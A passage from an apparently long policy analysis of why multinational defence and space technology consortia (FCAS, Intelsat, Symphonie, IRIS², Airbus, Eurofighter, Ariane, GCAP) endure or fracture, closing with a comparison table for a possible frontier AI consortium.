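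Partners can avoid some of these disputes by giving the learner work packages it already does well, as the FCAS partners tried to do with the drones. But firms want the packages they would learn most from, which are usually those the leader least wants to give away.

#### What different requirements cost

Carrier aircraft need a stronger undercarriage and must be able to land slowly on a short deck. A large nuclear missile needs room and lifting power. Suppose that a fighter without these abilities costs 10 to design and one with them costs 12:

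- France and Germany each develop their own: 12 + 10 = 22
- they develop one aircraft that does everything: 12
- they develop two versions that share 6 of the design work: 6 + 6 + 4 = 16

The common aircraft is by far the cheapest to develop. But if the two countries split the cost equally, Germany contributes 1 towards features it will not use, and also pays for the added weight in each aircraft it buys. Two versions, along the lines Faury offered in February, would spare Germany the added weight and still save 6 compared with separate aircraft. That is a large saving, though well below the 10 that the common aircraft would save.

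Different requirements therefore reduce the benefit of staying together, but they don't make a split worthwhile by themselves. The timing also suggests that they weren't the main cause. All three governments had known since 2019 at the latest that the aircraft had to serve French needs, and Merz raised the issue in public only after the companies had been fighting for most of a year. Bellanger said in October that he and his German counterpart still agreed on the future of air combat. He may have exaggerated their agreement because he had lost the project, but he had little to gain from doing so in a hearing about a national fighter.

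Merz's doubts may still have been sincere. Germany ordered American F-35s in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and was spending far more on defence for use in Europe. A capability that a government accepted in 2019 to secure a partnership can look like a waste of money a few years later. France could not drop the requirement because it had a nuclear deadline and planned a new carrier.

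### Testing other explanations

#### The interests of firms

One alternative explanation is that the companies simply pursued their own interests and strategic value had little to do with the break-up. The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik made firms central to *Armaments Among Allies* (1993), his account of European arms projects between 1975 and 1985. On this view, a project's fate depends on whether the leading arms companies gain from it and, if they don't, whether their governments can overrule them. Firms that can win enough orders at home and abroad have little use for partners, while weaker firms need them.

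Much of the FCAS record fits the view that the decision on the fighter depended heavily on Dassault, which would not have to pay for the new aircraft. Macron and Merz both tried to save the fighter. Pistorius said that the governments' "hands were tied", and both he and the Spanish defence minister, Margarita Robles, blamed industry. French finances also support this view. France's deficit was heading above 5 per cent of national income in 2026, which should have made the government keener to share costs, yet Dassault did not give way.

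Ministers have a reason to blame companies, however, and these companies depend on governments for their largest contracts. The French government could in principle have told Dassault to accept Airbus's terms or lose the work, but the threat would have been hard to believe because no other French company can design a fighter and France needs one to carry its nuclear missile. Dassault's bargaining power came from the strategic importance of what it makes. French governments had also spent decades protecting the country's ability to build fighters, which is partly why Dassault was so far ahead of Airbus.

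Firms' interests explain who resisted and why the leaders' efforts failed, but strategic value better explains why France had a firm that it could neither replace nor overrule.

#### The 50/50 split

In a note that Tran quotes, Jean-Pierre Maulny of the French research institute IRIS argues that the original mistake came in 2017, when the two governments settled on a 50/50 division under French leadership without asking whether it could work. He thinks they should later have given Dassault a larger share of the fighter, where it had more expertise. Pistorius seems to agree at least that the structure was wrong. He told reporters that Germany would not set up the programme the same way again, according to Aviation Week's *FCAS Drama Ends In German-French Fighter Divorce* (2026).

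Another weakness in the governance, Fiott points out, was that no outside body could settle disputes between the firms and governments. Disagreements about work packages therefore went to the French president and the German chancellor, who also had elections and other disputes to deal with. This explains a good deal about how FCAS failed, because each new phase reopened the division of work and the partners needed a summit each time to settle it.

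Better rules may not have been available. Maulny suggests that a joint company might have given Dassault and Airbus common interests, but that Dassault would have rejected one and Airbus would have considered taking Dassault over. Germany was also unlikely to accept a junior role easily. In the late 1990s the German aerospace firm Dasa insisted on an equal merger with British Aerospace, which wanted a larger share based on its valuation, and the deal never happened. In 1967 and 1985 France left before the partners had a detailed structure, so a bad division of responsibilities cannot explain those departures. In 2017 the governments probably chose equality because it was the only arrangement both could agree to, and put off deciding who would lead.

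#### New leaders and larger budgets

RUSI's analysts also describe a change in the politics. In 2017 France and Germany were both short of money for defence and wanted to repair their relationship. By 2026 Macron was weak at home and had limited influence over Dassault. Merz had a much larger defence budget than earlier chancellors, and he governed with the CSU, the conservative party of Bavaria, where most of Germany's combat aircraft industry is. The German car industry was in trouble, which made aerospace jobs more valuable.

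The change in Germany's finances and confidence best explains the timing of the break. Similar disputes over workshare and intellectual property had arisen before 2022, but political intervention had settled them. By 2026 Germany had more money and more confidence, so it had less reason to accept Dassault's terms. Its alternatives had improved, or at least its government thought so, but six months after the break it still had no agreed partner.

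Changes of political leader explain less about why the companies first fell out. Dassault and Airbus were already complaining about each other in public before Merz took office, and the 1967 and 1985 departures happened under quite different governments and budgets.

#### Why the cloud outlived the fighter

Strategic value alone does not explain the breakup, because France, Germany and Spain all want to continue with the combat cloud, which will carry some of the most sensitive information their air forces have. One person involved told reporters that Europe could live with several aircraft but needed a single cloud for all of them.

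This may be because a network is worth more to each member when the others use it, whereas a second type of fighter can do much the same job as the first. It may also be because no partner had a domestic firm determined to protect a cloud it had already finished. Fiott similarly thinks that future European defence projects should concentrate on technologies that no single company has already mastered.

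On this evidence, strategic value makes sharing know-how riskier, and the risk becomes acute when one partner is far ahead and can finish the work alone. But the cloud is a very recent comparison, and the fighter project also got through its research phases. It broke up only when the companies had to commit to building an aircraft.

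## Disputes over who may use and sell the result: communications satellites

Unlike the FCAS partners, who never had a finished fighter, governments twice built working communications satellite systems and then disputed who could use them and sell their services. Intelsat, founded in 1964 under American leadership, ran the first worldwide satellite network and remained an intergovernmental body for 37 years. Symphonie, which France and West Germany designed to compete with Intelsat, put two satellites into orbit but could not sell their services.

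### The bargain of 1964

The United States probably could have built the network without other governments. It launched the first communications satellite in 1958, and in 1960 the telephone company AT&T told the American regulator that it planned a global system. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which recommends Intelsat as a model for governing advanced AI, Washington preferred to have partners for foreign policy reasons. President Kennedy wanted a quick success in the space race and a network that would carry American influence to poor countries. AT&T's system would probably have served those countries poorly, because its satellites would have needed expensive ground stations and most telephone traffic was between America and Europe.

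The network also needed ground stations abroad and radio frequencies, and the frequencies were allocated by an international body in which each country had one vote. In this case, strategic value gave the leading state a reason to share, because much of the prestige and influence it wanted depended on other states taking part.

Congress provided for a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation or COMSAT, to set up the system together with organisations in other countries. In August 1964 the United States, Western European states, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements. Each member's votes matched its quota, the percentage of the investment that it paid. The founders based the quotas on estimates of long-distance telephone traffic. The annex to the UK Treaty Series' *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*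 (1966) lists them:

| | Votes out of 100 |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 |
| Britain | 8.4 |
| France | 6.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 |
| Other European states | 9.9 |
| Canada, Australia and Japan together | 8.5 |

States that joined later could take at most 17 per cent between them, and the founders' quotas would shrink in proportion. The American share, initially 61 per cent, could therefore fall no lower than 50.6 per cent (61 × 0.83), a majority however many states joined. Forethought gives the starting share as 60.1 per cent and the floor as 50.5 per cent, but 60.1 would have shrunk to 49.9, so the treaty's figure of 61 per cent is more likely to be right.

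The United States could decide routine matters alone, but it needed another 12.5 votes for fourteen kinds of major decision, including budgets, large contracts and charges. Canada, Australia and Japan, which the Americans had insisted on bringing into the talks as a counterweight to Europe, had 8.5 votes between them. At least four more had to come from European states, which could therefore block a major decision if they all voted together. For the satellites, budgets, contracts and launches of the first programme, however, the requirement dropped to 8.5 votes after sixty days. The United States could then proceed with the support of Canada, Australia and Japan alone, so the Europeans could delay the first network but not stop it. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

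COMSAT was both Intelsat's American member and the manager of its satellite system. Intelsat avoided the quarrel over design authority that troubled ELDO and FCAS by giving most of that authority to COMSAT, the partner with the most experience. COMSAT had ordered the first satellite before the other governments signed.

Intelsat had to buy the best equipment at the best price. It had to apply fair return, spreading contracts in proportion to members' quotas, only when bids were comparable. This must have suited American firms, which had a long lead. Members could use inventions from Intelsat contracts without paying royalties, but only to make equipment for Intelsat's network, and this free access did not cover launchers.

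### Why the Europeans signed

European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, then realised that their technology was not good enough. ELDO was only six months old and had flown just the first stage of its rocket. A minority share in the American network was therefore worth having, as it gave them a satellite service, a return on their investment, technical information and some say in how the system developed.

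The Europeans negotiated as a bloc and won a promise to replace the interim terms, a concession that later mattered a great deal. Intelsat's governing committee had to report on permanent arrangements by the start of 1969, and the United States had to call a conference within three months of the report. Both sides expected the American lead to shrink by then. The Americans made the concession because they cared most about the early decisions, especially the choice of satellite.

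A weakness of this promise was that the interim agreement would stay in force until a new one replaced it. The United States therefore stood to gain from delay, and its negotiators wanted the interim period to last as long as possible. The European governments were betting that they would have more bargaining power in five years, with no guarantee of what terms they would get.

A member could withdraw from Intelsat on three months' notice after settling its share of existing contracts, and it could refuse to contribute beyond its share of the first $200 million. CERN's founders, by contrast, had agreed to stay for at least seven years. Legal obstacles to leaving therefore do little to explain why Intelsat's founders stayed.

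### How the United States gave up control

Intelsat launched its first satellite, Early Bird, in April 1965 and reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The 1964 agreement had set a target of late 1967, so the network was about two years late, though this was still quick for an organisation only five years old.

The United States opened the promised conference in February 1969. Governments disagreed on so much that they needed a preparatory committee, a second conference in 1970 and a working group. The working group drafted a text based on a compromise that Japan and Australia had proposed. A third conference settled the terms in May 1971, and they took effect in February 1973, three years after the original target.

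The new treaty, INTELSAT's *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation* (1971), capped each member at 40 per cent of the votes on the board, however much it used the system. A major decision needed the support of either four governors with two-thirds of the votes, or all but three of the governors, regardless of their votes. The United States could prevent a two-thirds majority on its own, but it needed three allies to stop a decision from passing the second way. COMSAT became a contractor for six years, after which INTELSAT's own staff took over.

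Members also gained a way to build separate systems. A state that wanted its own domestic satellites had to consult Intelsat about technical compatibility. For international services, Intelsat also considered whether the new system would do it "significant economic harm". Its findings in both cases were only recommendations. Systems used solely for national security were exempt, so members never had to share their most sensitive communications with one another.

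This outcome is better than the theory of broken commitments predicts. The United States had a majority and could have stalled, but it accepted terms that ended that majority. It may have done so because it still needed foreign ground stations and goodwill, and had already got its way on the early decisions it cared about. Power also shifted slowly, which in Powell's analysis makes a bargain easier to keep, and the partners had nearly nine years and a scheduled negotiation in which to adjust.

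### Symphonie and the American launch terms

European governments were now formally free to compete with Intelsat, but the Symphonie satellite system shows that this freedom was of little use without a rocket. France and West Germany had begun working on Symphonie after their friendship treaty of 1963. They designed it to carry telephone calls, television, telexes and data through two satellites in geostationary orbit, where a satellite stays above the same point on the equator.

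The partners had hoped to launch on a European rocket, but ELDO's rocket never reached orbit. NASA launched the two satellites instead, in December 1974 and August 1975. According to Badenoch's *The unfinished Symphonie*, NASA's contract allowed only experimental and humanitarian use, which ended any prospect of competing with Intelsat.

The count of breakups lists Symphonie as delivered. That label is accurate for the partnership, which built the satellites it had planned, but it overstates the project's success because the satellites were barred from the commercial use that had justified them. The restriction came from outside, so it gave France and West Germany a shared grievance and no new reason to quarrel with each other.

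The United States also gained from it. Intelsat's rules could not stop a member from starting a competing service, but US control of the rockets could. This makes it hard to tell how much of Intelsat's early unity came from members liking the bargain and how much from their having no other way to launch satellites.

### How a refusal creates demand for a rival

Suppose a satellite business is worth 100 to a group of states. An American launch costs 10, and developing and using their own rocket costs 40. If the Americans are certain to allow commercial use, buying the launch leaves the group with 90 and building a rocket leaves it with 60. But if the Americans may forbid commercial use after the group has paid, buying yields 100p − 10 on average, where p is the chance of permission. Building is then better when p is below 70 per cent.

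| Value of the satellite business | Build a rocket if the chance of permission is below |
|---|---|
| 20 | Never worth building |
| 100 | 70% |
| 1,000 | 97% |

As the business becomes more valuable, less doubt about permission is needed to justify a rocket that would otherwise waste money. The table also fits the argument between Britain and France over ELDO's rocket. The two countries disagreed about both the value of the business and the chance of permission, so each position made sense on its own assumptions, and more evidence about the cost of rockets would not have settled the argument.

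The model leaves out the risk that the rocket fails, which was hard to ignore given ELDO's record. It also leaves out the benefit that a state with its own rocket may get better terms from a foreign supplier, since the supplier would only lose the business by refusing.

European governments had already agreed in 1973 to pay for the French-led rocket that became Ariane, so Symphonie was not the only source of European demand for a launcher. NASA's terms are better seen as confirming a French fear that was already shaping policy. They made it much harder to argue that Europe could rely on American launches. By the 1980s, European satellite operators had a rocket they could use without American permission.

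### Competition and privatisation

Intelsat's serious competition came from its own members and from fibre-optic cables. It began to compete with its members' domestic satellites in the 1970s and with regional systems, including Europe's Eutelsat and the Arab states' Arabsat, in the 1980s. In the 1990s it lost telephone traffic between fixed points to cables. The Soviet Union's rival organisation, Intersputnik, dated from 1971 but stayed small.

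Intelsat was vulnerable to competitors because it had to charge every user the same rate for the same type of service, although some routes were much busier than others. In an invented example, Intelsat carries three units of traffic on a busy route at a cost of 4 each, and one unit on a quiet route at a cost of 12. It covers its costs with a single price of 6. A competitor that serves only the busy route can charge 5. If Intelsat matches this price, it loses 4 overall because it must also lower the price on the quiet route. If it doesn't, it loses the busy route and has to double the price on the quiet route.

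Forethought describes much the same pressure. Competition in rich countries forced Intelsat to cut prices, and its rules extended the cuts to developing countries, where prices would otherwise have been much higher. Rich members were therefore supporting a service for others while their own firms had cheaper alternatives. The United States had been willing to pay for this as part of the Cold War, but had less reason to once the war ended. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

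### Whether Intelsat fractured

Under the definition used for the other consortia, Intelsat did not fracture. No founder withdrew, and it delivered global coverage before any serious rival appeared. It also kept a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade. This is a very good record for a project with commercial and military value.

Intelsat is better described as a success whose members later loosened their ties to it than as a consortium that slowly broke up. The members who set up Eutelsat did give up on the 1964 agreement's aim of a "single global" system, even though they stayed in Intelsat, and this was a breakup if a split into rival projects counts whether or not anyone leaves. But the split came well over a decade after Intelsat's network was working, and adding a second supplier after the first had delivered did far less damage than France did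 by leaving the five-nation fighter project.

The timing suggests that Intelsat loosened because its members gained alternatives. In 1964 the Europeans had neither competitive satellites nor a rocket, and they accepted an American majority. By 1971 they were planning their own satellites, and they got a cap on American votes and the right to build separate systems. They used that right for a regional commercial service in the 1980s, once they had a launcher. But other things changed over the same years. Fibre-optic cables would have taken much of Intelsat's telephone traffic even if its members had stayed united, and the end of the Cold War removed a political motive that had little to do with satellites.

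Intelsat's early success also depended partly on circumstances that a treaty cannot reproduce. The leading member was far enough ahead to manage the project without much argument, and it controlled the rockets its partners needed. A communications network also becomes more valuable to each user as others join, as with the FCAS combat cloud. The voting rules and the promise to renegotiate probably helped, but Intelsat is a single case, and nobody can say how long the same rules would have kept equally strong partners together.

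### IRIS² and Germany's separate network

European governments are now building another satellite network because they do not want to depend on an American one. IRIS² will provide secure communications for the European Union's governments, armed forces and emergency services, and later for businesses and the public. On 7 August 2026 the European Commission signed an agreement to start full deployment with SpaceRISE, a group of three satellite operators: SES of Luxembourg, Hispasat of Spain, and Eutelsat, which once competed with Intelsat.

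ESA's *IRIS² reinforced and accelerated as implementation advances* describes the current plan for a network of 348 satellites, 66 more than before. The extra satellites are for defence, security and emergency services. The first launches are due by 2029. Advanced Television's *EU Commission signs IRIS2 contracts* (2026) puts the total planned investment at more than €15.6 billion.

The motive became clearer in October 2026, when Ukraine's army reported restrictions on Starlink, the satellite network of the American company SpaceX. Connections failed on terminals moving faster than 160 kilometres an hour, including those on drones. Service later returned in part, but a limit remained, and it was unclear who had ordered it. Elon Musk denied that SpaceX was responsible and said the American government directly controlled Starshield, the version for governments and armed forces. Poland had paid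 for many of Ukraine's terminals, and its foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, publicly criticised Musk. These details come from Gândul's *Europa își construiește propriul Starlink*, a Romanian report based on Euronews' *Europe's answer to Starlink* (2026).

The EU had been working on IRIS² for about six years by then, so the restrictions did not prompt the project. But as with Symphonie, they gave people who already distrusted a foreign supplier a concrete example. Ukraine and its backers had paid for terminals but did not control how soldiers could use them.

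The partners in IRIS² have tried to settle early who may sell what. Hispasat will lead the lowest layer of satellites, below 750 kilometres, and has committed up to €600 million in exchange for commercial rights to the system. It will also be the main contractor for the ground stations and control systems, with a budget of more than €1.6 billion. *EU moves IRIS2 satellite project into full-scale deployment* (Pala, 2026) reports that Spain plans to invest between €1.6 billion and €2 billion, while Poland has promised €656 million and Hungary €500 million. Spain's investment and Hispasat's role look a lot like fair return, in which countries receive contracts in proportion to what they contribute, although the similar sums may be a coincidence. The larger network still needs more money from the EU budget for 2028 to 2034.

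Germany has an important part in IRIS² too. The Bremen company OHB signed a contract worth just under €1 billion on 31 August to build the 18 satellites that will fly in medium orbit, as hartpunkt's *IRIS²* (2026) reports. Yet the German armed forces are also developing their own network, SATCOMBw 4, with more than 100 satellites in low orbit. Gândul puts its cost at €8 billion to €10 billion, more than half the planned investment in IRIS². Up to 40 satellites could be working in 2029 and the full system from 2030.

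The Vietnamese newspaper report *Châu Âu xây mạng 348 vệ tinh* (An ninh Thủ đô) notes that the German network will be under national control and will first cover NATO's eastern flank. This suggests that Germany wants to avoid needing permission from its European partners as well as from American suppliers. IRIS² frees Germany from Washington's decisions, but in a crisis Germany would still have to share the capacity with other European governments. Germany may also have simpler reasons, such as a need for more military capacity than IRIS² will offer, a large defence budget and an interest in supporting its own space industry.

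Germany remains in IRIS², so its separate network does not amount to a split, and Intelsat's members also kept separate military systems without harming the joint one. But Intelsat was mainly a commercial service, while the main purpose of IRIS² is secure government communications. The two European networks are also due to begin launching at about the same time, and ESA lists securing launch services among the remaining tasks for IRIS². If rockets or money run short, Germany will have to decide which network comes first.

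## What held some strategic consortia together

Intelsat lasted while one member led it and the others had no rocket of their own. Airbus, the Eurofighter and the Ariane rocket also lasted, although their main partners were closer in strength. Each had a different arrangement that discouraged members from leaving or limited the damage when they did. These projects are included here because they survived, so it is hard to prove that the arrangements held them together. The best evidence comes from moments when a member wanted to leave.

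### Airbus: merging the partners

Britain, France and West Germany agreed in 1967 to develop a large airliner, the project that became Airbus, but Britain withdrew in 1969 because it doubted that the aircraft would sell. The British firm Hawker Siddeley stayed on as a subcontractor and made the wings. France and West Germany set up Airbus Industrie in 1970, Spain joined the next year, and Britain returned in 1979, when British Aerospace took a 20 per cent share. Airliners have little military use, but they promised a large commercial return and independence from American manufacturers.

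For its first thirty years Airbus was a partnership with hardly any factories of its own. Its owners were also its suppliers, and each kept its production costs secret from the others. Suppose a firm that owns 20 per cent of the partnership makes a section of the aircraft for $8 million and charges $10 million. It gains $2 million as a supplier and loses only $0.4 million as an owner, so it has a reason to overcharge.

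In 2000 the French, German and Spanish partners merged to form EADS. Airbus became a single company the following year, with EADS owning 80 per cent and BAE Systems, the successor to British Aerospace, owning the rest. BAE sold its stake in 2006, but the British wing factories stayed with Airbus and kept making wings. Because BAE could sell only its shares, its exit did not take engineers away from Airbus, as a partner's exit from a fighter project would.

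Airbus survived until the merger in 2000 because no partner could compete with Boeing alone, and each had specialised in parts that the others could not quickly replace. The governments had also lent money for development, which they would recover only if the aircraft sold.

When partners merge into one company, their national rivalry continues inside it. EADS had two chief executives, one French and one German, until 2007. Its A380 airliner ran about two years late, partly because engineers in Hamburg and Toulouse had used different versions of the same design software and the wiring did not fit. After a merger, governments also lose much of their say over where the work goes, which is easier to accept for an airliner than for a fighter.

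### Eurofighter: making exit expensive

The four countries that continued with the Eurofighter after France left in 1985 used penalties to keep one another in the programme. A government that withdrew or cut its order had to compensate the others, and by the production stage, cancelling an aircraft cost about as much as buying it.

Germany came closest to leaving the Eurofighter project in 1992. The Soviet Union had collapsed, reunification was expensive, and the defence minister, Volker Rühe, wanted to drop the aircraft. Germany stayed after its partners agreed to a cheaper version. It probably stayed partly because of what it would have owed them if it left, though the alternatives it studied also offered little saving. In 1998 the four governments committed themselves to 620 aircraft, and none has left since.

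Such penalties can make governments buy aircraft they don't want. If an aircraft costs 100 and cancelling it costs 90, a government will buy it even if it is worth only 11. Britain ordered more Eurofighters in 2009 partly to meet its obligations to the other three partners. But the partners could also release one another from these commitments, and by the mid-2010s they had ordered 472 aircraft, about three-quarters of the number they had promised to buy. In 2016 the four still faced hard decisions about production and damages, according to an article cited in *European Collaboration in the Development of New Weapon Systems* (Matthews, 2018).

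Partners who cannot afford to leave can still work together badly. In the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2024), Trevor Taylor of RUSI said each new idea went from one company to the others, then from one government to the others. Lucia Retter of RAND Europe cited cost estimates of about £7 billion in 1985 and £37 billion in 2011, though the two figures may not cover the same things.

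Penalties also work much better against some exits than others. In the three-state model used earlier, where an aircraft costs 60 to develop, state A has the strongest industry and can build a rival:

| Situation | A's gain from leaving, before any penalty |
|---|---|
| Returns of 240, at the outset | 24 |
| Returns of 240, halfway through, after A has learned from its partners | 66 |
| Returns of 2,400, at the outset | 600 |

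A penalty keeps A in only if it exceeds what A gains by leaving. In the last case it would have to be ten times the cost of the project, which no parliament is likely to accept. Penalties based on what an aircraft costs can therefore stop a government from leaving to save money, as Germany wanted to do in 1992, but they do little to stop one that expects to win a large market. France left the Eurofighter project before the penalties existed, so they were never tested on a partner like that.

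### Ariane: letting one state pay and decide

Under the 1973 agreement to develop the Ariane rocket, France took on a little over 60 per cent of the development cost and most of the risk of overruns. Its space agency, CNES, managed the project. Other states chose how much to contribute, and Britain paid only a few per cent. The same agreement gave Germany the lead on Spacelab, a laboratory to fly in the American space shuttle, and Britain the lead on a satellite for communicating with ships. Each of the three largest states got the project it most wanted straight away, so none had to rely on the promise of a later one.

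France's lead in Ariane was also easier to justify because France paid most of the cost. French firms could do most of the work and France would still have a return coefficient of about 1. In FCAS, by contrast, Dassault asked for a larger share of the work on the fighter than France was due to pay for.

Ariane first flew in December 1979 and by the 1990s was launching about half of the world's commercial satellites. No member has left the European Space Agency, which had grown to 18 members when ESA (2011), an account of the agency's history project, was published. Ariane's success had other causes besides good management. French engineers had been launching satellites on a national rocket since 1965, and the first Ariane used fairly cautious technology. Ariane also gained customers because of the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986.

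A dominant leader causes resentment, even if the effects take decades to appear. Germany now supports several private rocket companies, and Italy has taken back the marketing of its smaller Vega rocket from the French-led company that sells Ariane. In 2023 the European Space Agency's members agreed to choose future launchers by competition. Optional programmes also have a drawback, because states that pay little can still benefit. Britain's satellite makers, for example, gained a second source of launches from a rocket that other countries had mostly paid for.

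### When a shared threat holds partners together

France paid for most of Ariane because it wanted independence from the United States, so strategic value helped to hold that consortium together. DeVore and Stai (2019), in *When Collaboration Works*, make a similar argument about weapons. A joint project takes decades, during which military staffs or company managers may decide that it no longer suits them. Governments need a strong reason to overrule these opponents, and a threat they share with their partners provides one. A formal alliance also helps. Allies gain more from having the same equipment, and they worry less that a partner will cut off supplies, since neither wants to endanger the alliance.

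The European record only partly supports this. Britain, Germany and Italy completed the Tornado during the Cold War, and Germany's doubts about the Eurofighter became serious just after the Soviet threat disappeared. Taylor made the same connection when he told MPs that the Eurofighter's delays had built up after the Cold War ended. But France left two joint aircraft projects during the Cold War, and FCAS collapsed more than four years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Nearly all the European partners in these projects belonged to NATO, so membership cannot explain which projects broke up.

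*Why States Arm and Why, Sometimes, They Do So Together* compares a Brazilian transport aircraft with Europe's competing fighter projects. It argues, more cautiously, that arming has several causes and that different theories suit different kinds of weapon. On that view, a threat could hold one project together but do little for another.

A threat can also push partners apart, depending on what each could do alone. Suppose having a new fighter in time is worth 100 to each state, and the joint project has an 80 per cent chance of delivering it in time. What matters to a state thinking of leaving is how its own chances compare:

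| State | Chance of a fighter in time if it leaves | Effect of the threat |
|---|---|---|
| Has no fighter industry | 20% | 60 in favour of staying |
| Could build one with difficulty | 60% | 20 in favour of staying |
| Has a firm ready to build one | 90% | 10 in favour of leaving |

However serious a threat is, it won't affect a state's decision to stay or leave if the state is equally likely to get the technology either way. A laboratory's published results likewise don't affect a member's decision to leave, because the member can read them whether or not it stays. If the joint project falls behind, it becomes less likely to deliver, and the strongest partner has even more reason to leave. In FCAS, France had more reason to leave because it needed an aircraft to carry its next nuclear missile, and waiting for the partners to agree put the date at risk.

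The threat also changes budgets. Germany spent far more on defence after 2022, which made it less dependent on France. Strategic need is therefore most likely to hold partners together when none of them can meet it alone, they need the product at about the same time, and the joint project is on schedule. It is likely to divide them when one member is ahead and the project is slow.

### A test in progress: the Global Combat Air Programme

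Britain, Italy and Japan launched the Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP) in December 2022 to put a new fighter into service by 2035. It meets some of these conditions. Taylor called the three countries "something like equals" in technology and said that Japan, which worries about China and North Korea, would keep pressing to meet that date. None of them has a firm with Dassault's record of building complete fighters alone, although BAE Systems is already building a demonstrator aircraft in Britain. Japan has no mutual defence treaty with Britain or Italy, so if GCAP produces the fighter, it will show that partners can build one together without all being formal allies.

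#### A joint company and a common agency

The companies work through Edgewing, a joint venture of BAE Systems, Italy's Leonardo and a Japanese company backed by Mitsubishi Heavy Industries. A single agency signs contracts for the three governments, whereas at ELDO each government placed its own. In July 2026 the agency awarded Edgewing £4.6 billion for 18 months of work, according to Airforce Technology's *Edgewing secures £4.6bn deal for next stage of GCAP fighter project* (2026). But Edgewing's parent companies have not merged, so it resembles Airbus before 2001 more than Airbus today.

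The *Convention on the Establishment of the Global Combat Air Programme* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2024) gives each state the same number of representatives on the steering committee. It leaves the committee's decision rules, and the form and timing of each state's contributions, to later arrangements. The programme also proceeds one phase at a time, each needing approval, as FCAS did.

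#### Rising costs

Taylor and Retter both told MPs in January 2024 that they would prefer funding fixed for several years to the annual funding the treaty implied. Britain's budget then delayed the main contract by nine months and frustrated Japan, according to Indian Defense News' *UK, Italy And Japan Seal £4.6 Billion Contract With Edgewing* (2026). Shephard Media's *GCAP remains bright spot in UK rearmament efforts as international prospects widen* (2026) says the uncertainty had threatened to collapse the programme. This was not a near-exit, because Britain did not announce or threaten that it would withdraw. Britain has since committed £8.6 billion over four years.

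Italy has so far stayed in the GCAP fighter programme even though its expected bill for design and development has tripled. The estimate rose from €6 billion in 2021 to €18.6 billion, according to Defense News' *Italy faces GCAP warplane price tag topping $21 billion* (2026), and inflation explains only some of the increase. The opposition Five Star party complained that the government was using parliamentary committees as "cash dispensers". Free Malaysia Today's *Italy’s parliament approves €8.8bil for GCAP jet fighter programme* (2026) reports that a committee nevertheless approved €8.77 billion in February, with another €7.8 billion still to find. *Italy boosts GCAP fighter spending as Army vehicles take a hit* (Kington, 2026) reported in November that Italy had raised its spending on the fighter this year while cutting money for army vehicles.

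#### Whether to admit Germany

New members need the agreement of all three founders. Canada became an observer in July 2026, the programme's first expansion, according to *New British prime minister gains early defense win* (Young, Hepher and Plucinska, 2026). Germany is a harder case because it would want a share of the design work.

If the three founders split the cost equally, Italy's figure implies a total of about €56 billion. A fourth equal partner would reduce Italy's bill to about €14 billion, but also its share of the work from a third to a quarter. The saving would disappear if Germany's entry raised the total cost by a third. Taylor thought the most difficult partners were those using a project to catch up, because they want work they cannot yet do. Germany has more experience than Spain had when it joined the Eurofighter, but not in leading a design.

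The founders' positions on Germany joining are unclear. Minval Politika's *Италия выступила против Германии в разработке истребителя шестого поколения* relayed a *Financial Times* report that Italy and Japan feared delays and lost orders. The Italian government called the report "completely misleading". It said that Germany would become a full member sooner if it started as an observer, according to HotNews.ro's *Italia susține participarea Germaniei la programul pentru un avion de luptă*. Italy could want Germany to join eventually but prefer to settle the design first.

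Britain says it is open to German participation in the GCAP fighter project, so Japan's position is the main uncertainty, according to Європейська правда's *Мелоні погодилася на участь Німеччини у проєкті винищувача GCAP* (2026). Aviation Week's *GCAP Program Faces ‘Trade-Offs’ If More Partner Nations Enter* reports that Edgewing's chief executive, Marco Zoff, says more industrial partners could join without undue delay, though he has an interest in reassuring both the founders and possible customers.

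### A checklist for a draft agreement

Someone judging a proposed consortium can ask five questions about it. Each device that helps to hold members together also has a price:

| Question | What to look for | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Could any member do it alone? | A working prototype, a capable firm and the money to finish | Keeping that member may take a larger share of the returns or the lead |
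| Who decides? | One holder of design authority, and a way to settle disputes without a summit | Resentment, and in time rival projects |
| What does leaving cost? | Compensation that rises as partners share more know-how | Unwanted purchases, and partners who stay but obstruct |
| Who keeps the know-how? | Limits on what a leaver can use, and rights for those who stay to continue | Partners share less, and some work is done twice |
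| Can members opt out of parts? | A small compulsory core, with separate budgets for the rest | Some parts lack money, and states that pay little still benefit |

A sensible first question is whether any member could complete the project alone, because the answer affects which arrangements will work. If none could, their shared need may hold the partners together under ordinary rules. If one could, the agreement probably has to offer it the lead and make it pay for that role, as in Ariane. Exit penalties suit projects where members are more likely to leave to save money than to build the product alone. If two members could each build the product and both insist on leading, merging their firms may be the only lasting solution. If the firms refuse, governments should consider a narrower project.

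Know-how is the hardest issue to settle in a written agreement, partly because even strict terms could cover documents but not what engineers remember. The GCAP treaty commits the partners to support transfers of information between them "to the maximum extent possible", subject to national security and other laws, which leaves each government considerable room to refuse.

A country can opt out of part of a programme without leaving it. The GCAP agency can place contracts for requirements that only one or two of the three countries have. A similar arrangement could have let France pay for its own carrier and nuclear features in FCAS, though it would not have settled who led the design.

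Lorell and Lowell listed more features that seemed to help joint weapons projects succeed, including similar requirements and replacement dates, firms that actively want to collaborate, and a single chain of command. These are worth checking too, but the list leaves out what a member would lose by leaving and whether it could carry out the project alone. They mainly studied whether projects saved money and met military and political aims, and a project can do badly on all of these and still survive.

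The answers can change within a few years, as they did for Germany when it stopped needing the joint tank project, so partners should revisit the questions before each new phase. For GCAP, that means by about the start of 2028, when Edgewing's 18-month contract runs out.

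## Judging frontier AI by the same features

Companies were already building and selling frontier AI before any group of governments had agreed to build it together. A consortium would therefore have to win over the companies in the lead or compete with them. The older cases suggest which features would make that difficult:

| Feature | CERN | Launcher | Fighter | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
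| Military use | None, by treaty | Strong | Strong | Strong, and the same model serves civilians |
| Commercial return | Weak | Doubtful at first | Strong, through exports | Very strong: $17bn in a quarter for one company |
| Excludability | Low for results, high for membership benefits | High | High | High while the weights stay secret |
| Best outside option | Read the papers | Buy an American launch | Build alone (France) or buy American | Go alone (United States), buy access or use free models (others) |
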